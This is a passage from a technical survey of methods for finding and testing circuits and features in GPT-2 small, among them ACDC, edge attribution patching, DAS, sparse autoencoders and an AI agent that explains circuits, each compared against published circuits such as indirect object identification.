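Using KL divergence should in principle keep these heads in the circuit, since removing them makes the model more confident and so changes its predictions. But the change may be too small to pass the threshold. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the full model gives "Mary" 49%, and that deleting a negative head's edge raises this to 65% and scales all other words down proportionally. The KL divergence rises by about 0.054, just under the threshold of 0.0575, so ACDC deletes the edge. If a deletion instead halves the probability of "Mary",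 the divergence rises by about 0.14 and ACDC keeps the edge.

Deletions can also offset each other. Once ACDC has removed some of the heads that support "Mary", the circuit predicts "Mary" less strongly than the model does, and removing a negative head can bring the circuit's predictions closer to the model's.

When Conmy and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges and recovered the negative heads and the previous token heads. It also returned several heads that aren't in the published circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11. These count as false positives when the published circuit is the standard, but some may be real parts of the mechanism, since that circuit is incomplete. In the docstring task, for example, ACDC found a head, 1.0, that was not in the circuit Heimersheim and Janiak had evaluated, and they later added it because it improved performance.

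### Estimating the effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids ACDC's separate run for every edge by estimating the effects from gradients. Hanna and colleagues write the score of an edge from node u to node v as

EAP(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL(s)

The first factor is the difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs. The second is the gradient of the loss L with respect to the input of v, on the clean prompt s. Their product is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if v received u's corrupted output. The calculation takes little compute because all edges leaving u share the first factor and all edges entering v share the second, so it needs only one set of vectors for each node.

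The sign of an edge's score depends on how the loss is defined. Hanna and colleagues use L = −M, where M is a metric such as the logit difference. If corrupting an edge lowers the logit difference, the loss rises, so a positive score means the edge helps with the task. Edges from the negative name movers should get negative scores. A method that keeps the highest scores will discard these edges, as ACDC did when it maximised the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues therefore rank edges by absolute value. They point out that using the signed scores would give a circuit that performs better but omits components that are part of the model's behaviour.

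Syed, Rager and Conmy tested EAP in the 2023 paper *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. According to Hanna and colleagues, the method recovered manually identified circuits with high precision and recall, even though it estimated the effects of patching poorly. This is possible because a method can rank edges correctly even if it misjudges the size of their effects.

The estimate sometimes fails entirely, because a gradient describes how the loss responds to a very small change, while patching makes a large one. Suppose the loss falls by 1 as a component's activation rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat at higher activations. If the activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, patching raises the loss by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero even though the component is important.

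EAP can't use KL divergence as its loss. It computes gradients on the clean prompt with nothing patched, so the divergence compares the model's predictions with themselves. The divergence is then at its minimum of zero, and its gradient is zero for every edge.

Hanna and colleagues fix this with integrated gradients, a method for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a prediction. Their variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted and the clean prompt:

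EAP-IG(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m

Here z and z′ without a subscript are the token vectors of the whole clean and corrupted prompts, which the method blends before running the model. With m = 1, the only input is the clean prompt and the formula reduces to EAP. In the made-up example, if the activation moves in a straight line as the inputs blend, five steps put it at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is −1 at the first value and zero at the others, so the average is −0.2. Multiplying by the difference of −3 gives a score of 0.6, which is still below the true effect of 1 but no longer zero, as it was under EAP.

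Five steps were enough in practice, and three worked about as well. Averaging only the gradients at the clean and corrupted endpoints did as well on five of six tasks. The gain therefore seems to come mainly from using gradients at more than one point rather than from computing the integral accurately.

### What the gradient methods recovered

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with the manual circuits by taking the n highest-scoring edges, for n from 1 to 200, and plotting precision against recall. On greater-than, EAP-IG had better precision and recall than EAP for both nodes and edges. On IOI, the two methods were about equal for edges, while for nodes EAP-IG was ahead at first but fell slightly behind at high recall.

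Faithfulness followed much the same pattern. For this test the team built circuits differently, starting from the output and repeatedly adding the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into the circuit so far. They did this because just taking the top edges often leaves nodes with nothing connected to them. On greater-than, EAP-IG circuits were more faithful than EAP circuits by about 0.1 at small sizes. On IOI, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on actually patching each edge, also scored by logit difference, quickly passed 0.8.

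The IOI result suggests that something other than the zero-gradient problem limits both methods on that task, but Hanna and colleagues don't identify it. The cause may be poor estimates for edges whose effect depends on several later heads, as in the chain from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, but nobody has shown this.

The team also checked whether EAP-IG works better because it estimates patching effects more accurately. On average, its errors are smaller than EAP's by only a tiny fraction of their size, and its ranking of all edges agrees less well with the true ranking than EAP's does. But EAP-IG does better on the few dozen most important edges. On every task, its scores also have a linear correlation above 0.8 with the patching effects, a level EAP's scores never exceed. Most of the 32,000 edges hardly matter to any task, so ranking the top edges correctly matters more than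 ordering the rest.

### Training a mask over the whole model

Patching and its approximations mostly judge edges one at a time. An alternative is to adjust all the components together, as Subnetwork Probing does, so that the method can take account of how they interact. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, add noise for this purpose instead of using corrupted prompts. For an attention head with activation h, the model receives

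ĥ = λh + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as the head's activations over a batch of prompts, and λ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the head works normally, and at 0 it passes on only noise. Training minimises two quantities together. One is the KL divergence between the noisy model's predictions and the original's, which favours leaving important heads alone. The other penalises the information that gets through the noise, which favours drowning out everything else. After training, the heads with the largest weights form the circuit. A version for edges gives each edge its own weight.

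The name refers to the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing data while keeping what is needed for a prediction. A practical advantage is that researchers don't have to design corrupted prompts for each task. In patching, the choice of those prompts determines what can be found. However, the noise removes everything a head conveys, so it can't isolate the information that differs between two chosen prompts.

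Bian and colleagues compared IBCircuit with ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and attribution patching using node-level ROC curves. IBCircuit had the best curve of the four on IOI but was behind ACDC on greater-than. They suggest that greater-than is harder for their method because the task has many right answers. The published circuit used as the reference could also affect the result, because MLPs do most of the computation in the greater-than circuit and IBCircuit's node-level version covers only attention heads. The comparison may therefore depend on a handful of heads.

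The curves are also coarse, because the team varied the circuit size from 10% to 100% of the nodes in steps of 10%. With 144 heads, the first two points correspond to about 14 and 29 heads. A perfect method would find roughly half of the 26 IOI heads at the first point and all of them at the second, so most of the remaining points are for circuits too large to be informative.

For edges, Bian and colleagues report how well the circuits perform rather than how closely they match the published ones. On both tasks, IBCircuit did better than ACDC and EAP at the same number of edges. On greater-than, it kept a probability difference above 50% and a KL divergence below 0.15 even in very sparse circuits. IBCircuit therefore did worse than ACDC on heads for greater-than but better on edges.

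### The same methods on a different graph

Zheng, He and colleagues (2027), in *S³martCirc*, a paper with the date of a forthcoming conference, train a mask that also labels what each component does. Every component gets three learned weights that sum to one, for "unimportant", "passthrough" and "functional". A passthrough component mostly moves information, while a functional one transforms it. Training alternates between two steps:

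1. Adjust the weights so that the model without the unimportant components keeps its original predictions and gives the right answer.
2. For each remaining component, compare how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another before and after it acts. If the pattern of similarities changes a lot, shift the weight towards "functional". If it hardly changes, shift it towards "passthrough".

Their graph includes individual MLP neurons as well as heads. GPT-2 small has 36,864 of these neurons and 144 heads, so the 26 IOI heads make up less than 0.1% of the components. A random set of 200 components would contain about 0.14 IOI heads on average.

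Zheng and colleagues set the circuit size to 50, 100, 150 and 200 nodes and counted the share of the published IOI nodes that each method recovered. S³martCirc recovered more than every other method except activation patching, which was comparable but took more than two hours on IOI, compared with about eight minutes for S³martCirc. The other mask-based methods recovered far fewer of the published nodes, even when they could choose 200. Zheng and colleagues say that full recovery isn't achievable because there are so many nodes to choose from. The number of nodes makes full recovery hard but not impossible, since a list of 50 has room for all 26 heads.

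The comparison may also favour their method somewhat. One setting controls the weight given in training to matching the original predictions rather than producing the right answer. Of the several values they tried, the one they used for IOI recovered the most of the published circuit. They found that relying on KL divergence alone made the results much worse. Conmy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about KL divergence with ACDC, so the best criterion seems to depend on the algorithm.

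The other test removes the circuit from the model and leaves the rest in place. If the circuit contains the components required for the task, accuracy should fall sharply. The table gives averages over three runs on IOI in GPT-2.

| Method | Nodes in the circuit | Fall in accuracy after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| S³martCirc | 76 | 96% |
| Activation patching | 39 | 71% |
| Attribution patching | 48 | 13% |
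| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 38 | 0.2% |
| Edge Pruning, adapted to nodes | 38 | 0% |
| Random choice | 77 | 0% |
| IBCircuit | No connected circuit | – |

S³martCirc has the largest effect, but with nearly twice as many nodes as activation patching, whose results varied a lot between runs. The test measures whether the model depends on these components, not whether they can do the task alone. A large drop in IOI accuracy doesn't by itself show that the method found a mechanism specific to the task, because removing neurons that the model depends on for all text would also lower accuracy.

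The results in the bottom half of the table are more puzzling. IBCircuit had the best IOI curve in its own study but finds nothing usable here. Edge Pruning, a 2024 method by Bhaskar and colleagues that uses gradients to learn which edges to remove, does no better than random choice. But Zheng and colleagues had changed it to select nodes, which it wasn't designed to do, so this result is a poor basis for judging it. IBCircuit's node-level version had chosen among 144 heads, but here it had to choose among about 37,000 components and then return a set that connects the input to the output. A method's score evidently depends on the graph as much as on the method, even when the model, task and published circuit are the same.

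On the acronym task, S³martCirc recovered four of the eight published heads (1.0, 8.11, 10.10 and 11.4). As Zheng and colleagues had expected, it labelled the previous-token head 1.0 as passthrough and the letter mover head 11.4 as functional. Its labels for 8.11 and 10.10 differed from the ones they expected, and they explain this by saying that both heads can play more than one role.

These labels are a weak test of whether the method recovers how the circuit works. Zheng and colleagues classify name movers as functional because they change the scores of particular names, but a name mover copies the name it attends to, which could equally count as passing information along. Name movers and negative name movers also share a label even though they have opposite effects on the answer. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their two roles are deliberately coarse and don't replace the detailed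 ones from manual analysis.

### Keeping only the stable edges

All these methods depend on the prompts they receive, and a different sample can produce a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, add a procedure that can go around any of the algorithms and keeps only the components that survive changes to the sample. On GPT-2 small they used it with EAP-IG:

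1. Make many random subsets of the prompts by deleting each prompt with probability p.
2. Run EAP-IG on every subset.
3. For each edge, calculate the share of runs that included it.
4. If the share is above a threshold τ, certify the edge as part of the circuit. If the share of runs that excluded it is above τ, certify it as outside. Otherwise, make no decision and leave it out.

With a chosen level of statistical confidence, the certified decisions would stay the same for any set of prompts that differs from the original by at most r insertions, deletions or replacements, where

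r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For example, with τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5. Deleting more prompts per run increases r but leaves each run with less data. In this example, a run would use about 100 out of 1,000 prompts.

Anani and colleagues tested the procedure on IOI, a harder version of IOI, and greater-than. They report circuits with up to 80% fewer edges than uncertified ones, at the same or higher accuracy. The 80% figure is the best case, but it suggests that many edges in an ordinary EAP-IG circuit are there because of the particular sample.

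The guarantee covers stability, not correctness. If EAP-IG gives an important edge a score near zero on every subset, every run will exclude it and the procedure will certify its exclusion. Five prompts are also a small part of a large dataset, and a new sentence template would usually change far more of them. Leaving out unstable edges makes the circuit smaller and may lower its recall against a published one, for example if those edges include connections to backup heads, which the IOI key contains.

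### Which scores can be compared

Results can be ranked against each other only if they share an answer key, a graph and a measure. Even the node-level ROC curves of Conmy and colleagues and of Bian and colleagues can't be compared, because the studies treat MLPs differently.

| Method | Key | Measure | Result | Comparable with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC / Subnetwork Probing / HISP | IOI, 1,041 edges | Area under the ROC curve, KL divergence and corrupted activations | 0.869 / 0.823 / 0.789 | Each other |
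| ACDC / Subnetwork Probing / HISP | Greater-than, 262 edges | Same | 0.853 / 0.806 / 0.693 | Each other |
| ACDC, one run | IOI, 26 heads | Heads returned that are in the key | 9 of 9 (recall 35%) | Not with the areas |
| ACDC, one run | Greater-than, 262 edges | Edges returned that are in the key | 68 of 68 (recall 26%) | Not with the areas, nor with the IOI run |
| EAP and EAP-IG | IOI without MLPs | Precision and recall, top 1 to 200 edges | About equal for edges | Each other |
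| EAP and EAP-IG | Greater-than with MLPs | Same | EAP-IG ahead | Each other |
| IBCircuit | IOI and greater-than, nodes | ROC curve | Best of four on IOI; behind ACDC on greater-than | The other methods in the same study |
| S³martCirc | IOI, nodes | Share recovered with 50 to 200 nodes | Similar to activation patching, above most others | The other methods in the same study |
| S³martCirc | Acronyms, 8 heads | Share recovered | 50% | Not with the IOI shares |
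| Certified Circuits with EAP-IG | None for this figure | Reduction in edges at the same or higher accuracy | Up to 80% | Uncertified EAP-IG only |

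## Tests of methods that look for features and directions

The methods in the previous section identify heads, edges or neurons. But a single head can carry several pieces of information. The S-inhibition heads, for example, pass on both the subject's name and its position. Many researchers therefore look for directions within a component's activations. A direction is a fixed combination of the numbers in an activation vector, and they hypothesize that a model represents a concept by how far the vector extends along a particular direction.

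Wang and colleagues' account of the IOI circuit predicts which variables the model should represent at each stage, although they did not publish a list of directions for a new method to match item by item. The three variables are the IO name, the S name, and the position, meaning which of the two names comes first. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, worked out what should happen if someone changes one variable at a given place in the circuit.

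| Place in the circuit | Variables it should carry | Expected effect of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition heads | S name, position | Changing either lowers the logit difference; changing the IO name does nothing |
| Queries and keys of the name movers | S name, position (queries); both names (keys) | Changing the S name or position in queries and keys together does little harm, since the two still agree on which name to avoid |
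| Outputs of the name movers | IO name | Changing it changes the answer; changing the others does little |

### Patching a single direction

The simplest method of this kind is to patch one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If a is the activation on the source prompt, b the activation on the prompt under test, and v a direction of length one, then

patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v

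Researchers can choose the direction v with distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and others introduced in 2023. DAS uses gradient descent to find the direction along which patching changes the model's output in the intended way.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a successful patch doesn't show that the model normally uses the patched direction, v. For the patch to work, v must differ between the two prompts and must be able to affect the output. But v can get these properties from two unrelated parts. One, which they call "causally disconnected", differs between the prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. The other part is "dormant", meaning that it can change the output but normally has the same value on both prompts.

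Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ does any copying. Unit h₁ also holds x, but its output weight is zero, and h₂ has a weight of 2 but is always zero. Suppose we patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the diagonal between h₁ and h₂:

1. The hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) for the source and (1, 0, 1) for the target.
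2. They extend 5/√2 and 1/√2 along v, so the patch adds (4/√2)·v, which is (2, 2, 0).
3. The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

Patching h₃ would have given the same output, but this patch leaves h₃ at 1. Instead, the difference in h₁ pushes h₂ to a value it never takes in a normal run. Anyone looking only at the output would conclude that the network stores its input along v.

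Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden neurons but outputs a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the rest of the model. The team chose the layer 8 MLP, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role to it. The team patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, and measured the fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value. A fall above 100% means that, on average, the subject's logit is now higher than the indirect object's.

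| What they patched at the last word | Fall in logit difference | Share of patches after which the model predicted the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
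| The same direction without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one direction in the MLP nearly halves the logit difference, yet replacing the whole layer's activation slightly increases it. Most of the effect also disappears when the direction's disconnected part is removed, even though that part cannot influence the output by itself. In the most convincing test, the team replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with an even larger effect. Such a direction therefore doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned about names.

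The evidence for the direction in the residual stream was much stronger. The team used the name movers to calculate the direction that most shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the residual stream direction was 0.78, where 1 means the same direction and two random directions would score around 0.03. The S-inhibition heads also write to the residual stream direction, as the published circuit predicts. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers pass on at a given position goes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch.

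They considered another explanation for the MLP result. The layer might contain two directions that both carry the position signal but normally cancel each other out, and patching one would stop them from canceling. They thought this unlikely, partly because their argument predicts such a direction in almost any MLP between two heads that communicate, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task. However, the evidence that the layer 8 MLP is unimportant comes from interventions on that layer alone, which can miss MLPs that matter only in combination. The random-weights result doesn't have this limitation.

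### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view, these directions reflect how a network represents information, and a method should be able to find them. The activations that real inputs produce almost always vary partly along dimensions that later layers ignore, so a useful direction can have a disconnected part without anything being wrong.

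They support this with the toy network. Direction h₃, which everyone agrees does the copying, also splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and a second part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Patching from 5 into 1 with only the second part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. This removes 80% of the effect, so the test would wrongly classify h₃ as an illusion.

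This result depends on whether the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is rescaled. Its length is less than one, and Wu and colleagues use it at that length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line it spans, which means rescaling it to length one. The patched activation is then (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5, so the whole effect remains. But the whole effect also remains for the misleading diagonal between h₁ and h₂. The network has a single output, so only one line through the hidden space affects it, and both directions reduce to that line. With rescaling, the test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. The toy example shows how a dormant pathway works, but it is a poor guide to how well the test works in GPT-2.

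Whether h₃ or the diagonal counts as the real mechanism also depends on the basis chosen for the hidden units. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the hidden units gives the diagonal the role of h₃. They reply that doing the same in GPT-2 would mean mixing MLP activations with residual stream activations, and that heads and MLPs seem to do different enough jobs to be kept apart.

The other objection is about the size of the effect. Wu and colleagues judge a direction by how often the patch produces the predicted answer. For the MLP direction this was 4.2%, although the model does the task correctly 91.6% of the time, and they see that as a failure to find anything. In their work on Alpaca, a larger language model, they had reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the logit difference, which the patch reduced by 46.7%. Their reason is that several components usually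 contribute to a signal, and three components with an effect of this size would together change the answer. A fall of 46.7% from a typical logit difference of 3.5 leaves about 1.9, which still favours the right name by more than six to one. Both descriptions are accurate, but a researcher who required a high rate of changed answers would have rejected this direction.

The conference version (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) is more cautious and adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who helped write the reply, also co-authored this version. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the purpose of the method. A direction that works through a dormant pathway shows what can change the model's answer, but it doesn't explain how the model normally arrives at it.

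### A yardstick for sparse autoencoders

DAS needs someone to specify the variable in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to find all the directions in a set of activations without labels. For an activation a, it calculates a list of feature strengths f and then an approximation â:

f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b) + c)

â = W_dec f + b

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and b and c are learned constants. Training minimises the squared error between a and â plus a penalty on the sum of the feature strengths, so that only a few features are active at once. A low error doesn't show that the model uses these features, and for most activations nobody knows which features it does use.

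IOI is one of the few tasks for which researchers have a good idea of the variables involved. Makelov and colleagues used this to build a dictionary of features by hand, as a standard for the autoencoders. The feature for "the IO is Mary" is an average:

u(IO = Mary) = average activation when the IO is Mary − average activation over all prompts

They approximated each activation as the overall average plus three such features, one each for the IO name, the S name and the position. They did this for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in the circuit, using 20,000 prompts. Plain averages work here because the three variables are independent in the dataset. The team recommends regression for other data.

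To change the IO from Mary to Alice, they subtracted the feature for Mary and added the one for Alice. They then compared the model's prediction with the one it makes when the same parts receive their real activations from a sentence about Alice. The two predictions agreed more than 80% of the time for every variable and place they tested. For the S name, this is weak evidence, because the model often makes the same prediction without the edit. Overall, though, the result supports both the dictionary and the published circuit. The variables Wang and colleagues identified are enough to describe most of what these heads contribute to the task.

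The team then trained two sets of autoencoders on the same parts of the model, one on IOI sentences and the other on ordinary web text. They ran the same kinds of test on all three dictionaries.

| Test | Hand-built dictionary | Autoencoders trained on IOI | Autoencoders trained on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model still do the task with the approximations? | Yes, close to normal | Significantly worse, but not a collapse | Notably worse again |
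| How many features must change to edit a variable? | One removed and one added | Up to six for the position; limited success with the IO name | Often 32 or more |
| Do features match the task's variables? | By construction | Many do | Many do |

The team also ran the first test in reverse, removing the approximation and keeping only what it had missed. If the approximation contains everything relevant, removing it should do as much damage as mean ablation.

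The editing test did not require a feature to stand for any particular variable. An algorithm compared the original activation with the one from the changed sentence and picked the few features whose removal or addition brought the two closest together. It could pick different features for each prompt. This flexibility favors the autoencoders, since a useful dictionary may divide up the information in an unfamiliar way. Even so, their most successful edits removed a larger share of the activation than the hand-built edits did.

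Some of this control was weak compared with a baseline. The team trained further autoencoders on IOI sentences but kept their feature directions random. These did much worse than the ordinary IOI-trained ones, so the editing test does detect something that the autoencoders learned. But the random-direction autoencoders did about as well as those trained on web text, the kind researchers normally use. The team had not tuned its autoencoders thoroughly, so the result doesn't set a limit on what the method can achieve.

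To label features, the team compared the prompts that activate a feature with the prompts that have some property, such as "the IO is Mary and comes first". They allowed combinations of properties, including groups of up to 10 names, or 30 for the autoencoders trained on web text. The match score, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The labels agreed with the published role of every head. They also had some causal support in the IOI-trained autoencoders. Keeping only features with an F1 of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing those features caused much of the performance loss that mean ablation causes. The autoencoders trained on web text had similar labels, but editing a variable with them took far more changes. Sensible feature labels are therefore not enough to show that a dictionary separates the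 variables well.

### Features that the training misses or splits

Results from the queries of name mover head 10.0 suggest why the autoencoders fell short. These queries contain both the IO name and the S name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. But across a wide range of training settings, the autoencoders learned many features for individual IO names and very few for S names.

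Makelov and colleagues noticed that the hand-built IO features were slightly larger than the S features. When they subtracted part of the IO features from the activations and retrained the autoencoders, the autoencoders found more S names, and the number rose steadily with the amount subtracted. An autoencoder can apparently miss a variable that matters to the model because another variable in the same place is slightly stronger, an effect they call occlusion.

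The position has only two values, yet the autoencoders often spread it over ten or more features, each active on a small group of sentences with no obvious meaning in common. Overfitting doesn't fully explain this, since autoencoders with different starting values or training data produced similar features more often than chance would predict. In a toy model with two clusters of points, an autoencoder with many features can reach a lower training loss than an ideal one with a single feature per cluster. The training objective itself can therefore favour splitting a variable that a person would treat as one.

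The same analysis found that the queries of name mover 10.0 contain the IO name, in addition to the information about the subject that Wang and colleagues describe. The information about the IO name lowers the head's attention to the IO. A new method that found this information would be right, even though the published description doesn't mention it.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) also studied the IOI circuit, including its position signal, using sparse autoencoders trained on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers. Makelov and colleagues report that the learned features were consistent with the circuit. This consistency doesn't show whether the features are better than other ways of dividing up the same outputs.

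### Finding heads from sparse codes

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, used features for a different purpose, which was to recover the list of heads. Their method needs no ablation and no measure of performance:

1. Write positive prompts that require the circuit and similar negative prompts that have no correct answer. For IOI, the negative prompts replace the second mention of the subject with a third name.
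2. Record the output of every head, averaged over the token positions.
3. Train one autoencoder with 200 features on ten of these prompts.
4. For each head and prompt, keep only the number of the strongest feature. This is the head's code.
5. Score each head by the share of its codes that appear only on positive prompts, and select the heads with the highest scores.

Suppose a head produces codes 5, 17 and 40 on the positive prompts and only 17 on the negative ones. Two of its three codes appear only on the positive prompts, so its score before normalisation is 2/3. A head that produces the same codes on both kinds of prompt would score zero.

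The procedure usually takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small. O'Neill and Bui report a larger area under the ROC curve for their method than for ACDC, Subnetwork Probing or HISP on both IOI and greater-than. ACDC did better in only one comparison, on the docstring task. The method also found the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, which ACDC tends to miss. This makes sense because the score measures only whether a head behaves differently on the two kinds of prompt, not whether it helps or hurts the right answer.

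The method would select a head that responds to a repeated name even if that head doesn't influence the model's prediction. In the greater-than task, a positive prompt such as "The AI war lasted from 2024 to 20" becomes negative when the last number changes to "19". This makes a valid end year impossible, but it also removes the repetition of "20", so a head that only detects repeated tokens could score highly. The method could find the greater-than circuit's two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, for this reason alone.

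The comparison also understates how well ACDC can perform. O'Neill and Bui averaged each competing method's results over two criteria, KL divergence and the task's own metric. ACDC had done much better with KL divergence, so its average is lower than its result with that criterion alone. However, someone studying a new task wouldn't know which criterion to choose, and the code method doesn't require that choice. The code method's results also changed little when O'Neill and Bui varied the number of features and the sparsity penalty.

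The method's "edge-level" version counts how often pairs of codes from two heads occur together, but then adds up the results for each head, so it selects heads rather than connections. Both versions also leave out the MLPs, which do most of the computation in the greater-than task.

Researchers can study MLPs with a transcoder, which receives an MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output through a small number of active features. An autoencoder, by contrast, reproduces the activation it receives. A transcoder can therefore stand in for the MLP when someone traces a computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) used greater-than as a case study. The task suits the method because features might be easier to interpret than the many neurons that share the comparison. The published circuit can confirm that a transcoder has been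 applied to the right layer, but it can't confirm the transcoder's explanation of what happens there, because the original study left that question open.

### An audit of the model's failures

The studies so far mostly concern sentences the model gets right. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for features that distinguish failures from successes. They generated 300 IOI prompts with 29 names, eight places and eight objects, and GPT-2 small got 79.7% of them right.

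This figure isn't comparable with the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues reported. The 2026 audit counts an answer as correct only if the first word the model produces is the IO name, whereas Wang and colleagues only required the model to rank the IO above the subject. On the same prompts in the dataset of Makelov and colleagues, the model ranked the IO above the subject about 99% of the time, but the IO was its top prediction only about 91% of the time.

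The audit used a public set of autoencoder features for the residual stream entering layer 8 and averaged their activations over the last three tokens of each prompt. Of the 24,576 features, 146 differed significantly between the 61 failures and the 239 successes. The feature with the largest standardised difference, number 17,491, was about 56 times as active on failures as on successes. An automatic labelling system had described it as a feature for cryptographic keys.

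The explanation was in the prompts. One of the eight objects was "the keys", and the feature was almost silent on all the others. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with keys (93.3%) and on 19 of the remaining 255 (7.5%). It would have been easy to conclude that the model confuses house keys with encryption keys and then picks the wrong name. Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered this explanation and tested it in three ways:

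| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove feature 17,491 from the residual stream on the 45 prompts | Accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is one more failure |
| Predict failure from the raw residual stream instead of from features | Area under the ROC curve 0.929, against 0.927 for the 100 most discriminating features and 0.839 for feature 17,491 alone |
| Repeat the audit with five random samples of prompts | Failure rate with "the keys" between 75% and 93.3% each time; 17,491 was the top feature only once |

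The effect of "the keys" is therefore real, but the feature doesn't explain it. Removing one feature at one layer can't rule out a cause that involves several features or an earlier layer. The check on the raw activations also shows that the autoencoder added readable labels but didn't improve the predictions.

A simpler possibility is that the failures come from how the audit scored answers. "Gave the keys to" can continue with "the", as in "the keys to the car", and the audit would count that as a failure even if the model still preferred Mary to John. Moghadasi and Ghaderi don't report which words the model produced instead of the right name. If most were not names, the failures have little to do with the IOI circuit, which explains only how the model chooses between the two names.

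The choice of layer also limits what the audit can show about the circuit. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expected the residual stream to represent the candidate answer by layer 8. But at the input to that layer, two of the four S-inhibition heads (8.6 and 8.10) and all of the name movers have yet to run. With the prompts with keys excluded, only five features still differed significantly between failures and successes.

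## Tests of AI agents that explain circuits

Wang and colleagues found the heads in the IOI circuit and explained what each group of heads does. Most automated methods leave the explaining to people. Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent to do it and scored its explanations against published ones. The explanations scored well, but the team concluded that such a comparison can be seriously misleading, partly because the model behind the agent had already learned about the IOI circuit.

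### How the agent works

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1, a language model from Anthropic. It receives a list of the circuit's components, the token position where each one acts, and 20 prompts for the task. It studies one component at a time, starting with attention patterns and logit lens results for ten of the prompts, and then works in rounds:

1. Analyse the latest results.
2. Write down several hypotheses that could explain them.
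3. Choose new experiments, including activation patching, on the given prompts or on new ones it makes up.
4. When one hypothesis seems well supported, stop and write a short description of the component's role.

On average, the agent needed 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar descriptions, without running further experiments.

In one run on head 9.9, a name mover, the agent saw that the head attended mostly to the person who wasn't giving anything. It tried other verbs ("Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to") and sentences with three people. It concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action and makes that name more likely.

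The agent's explanation of head 9.9 is close to the published one but differs in two ways. Wang and colleagues found that the head copies whichever name it attends to, and that earlier heads steer its attention away from the repeated name. The agent concluded that head 9.9 selects the name by itself, perhaps because it studied the head in isolation. It also concluded that the head passes on structural information rather than a name's identity, which conflicts with the evidence from the head's weights.

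### Scoring an explanation

The team used six published circuit analyses, four of them in GPT-2 models.

| Model | Task | Published groups | Components in the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI | 6 | 18 heads |
| GPT-2 small | Acronyms | 3 | 8 heads |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 2 | 8 heads and 4 MLPs |
| GPT-2 medium | Coloured objects | 3 | 27 heads |
| Pythia-160M | IOI | 7 | 14 heads |
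| LLaMA-7B | Entity tracking | 4 | 64 heads |

A second language model, GPT-5, acts as judge. It reads one of the agent's explanations and picks the published group description that fits it best. The team calculated three scores:

- Component functionality accuracy is the share of components whose individual explanations the judge matches to the right published group.
- Cluster functionality accuracy applies the same test to the agent's description of each group. For each group, it takes the share of members that belong to the published group the judge picked, and then averages over the groups.
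- Component assignment accuracy ignores the descriptions. An algorithm pairs the agent's groups with the published ones so that they share as many components as possible, and the score is the share of components that end up in the right pair.

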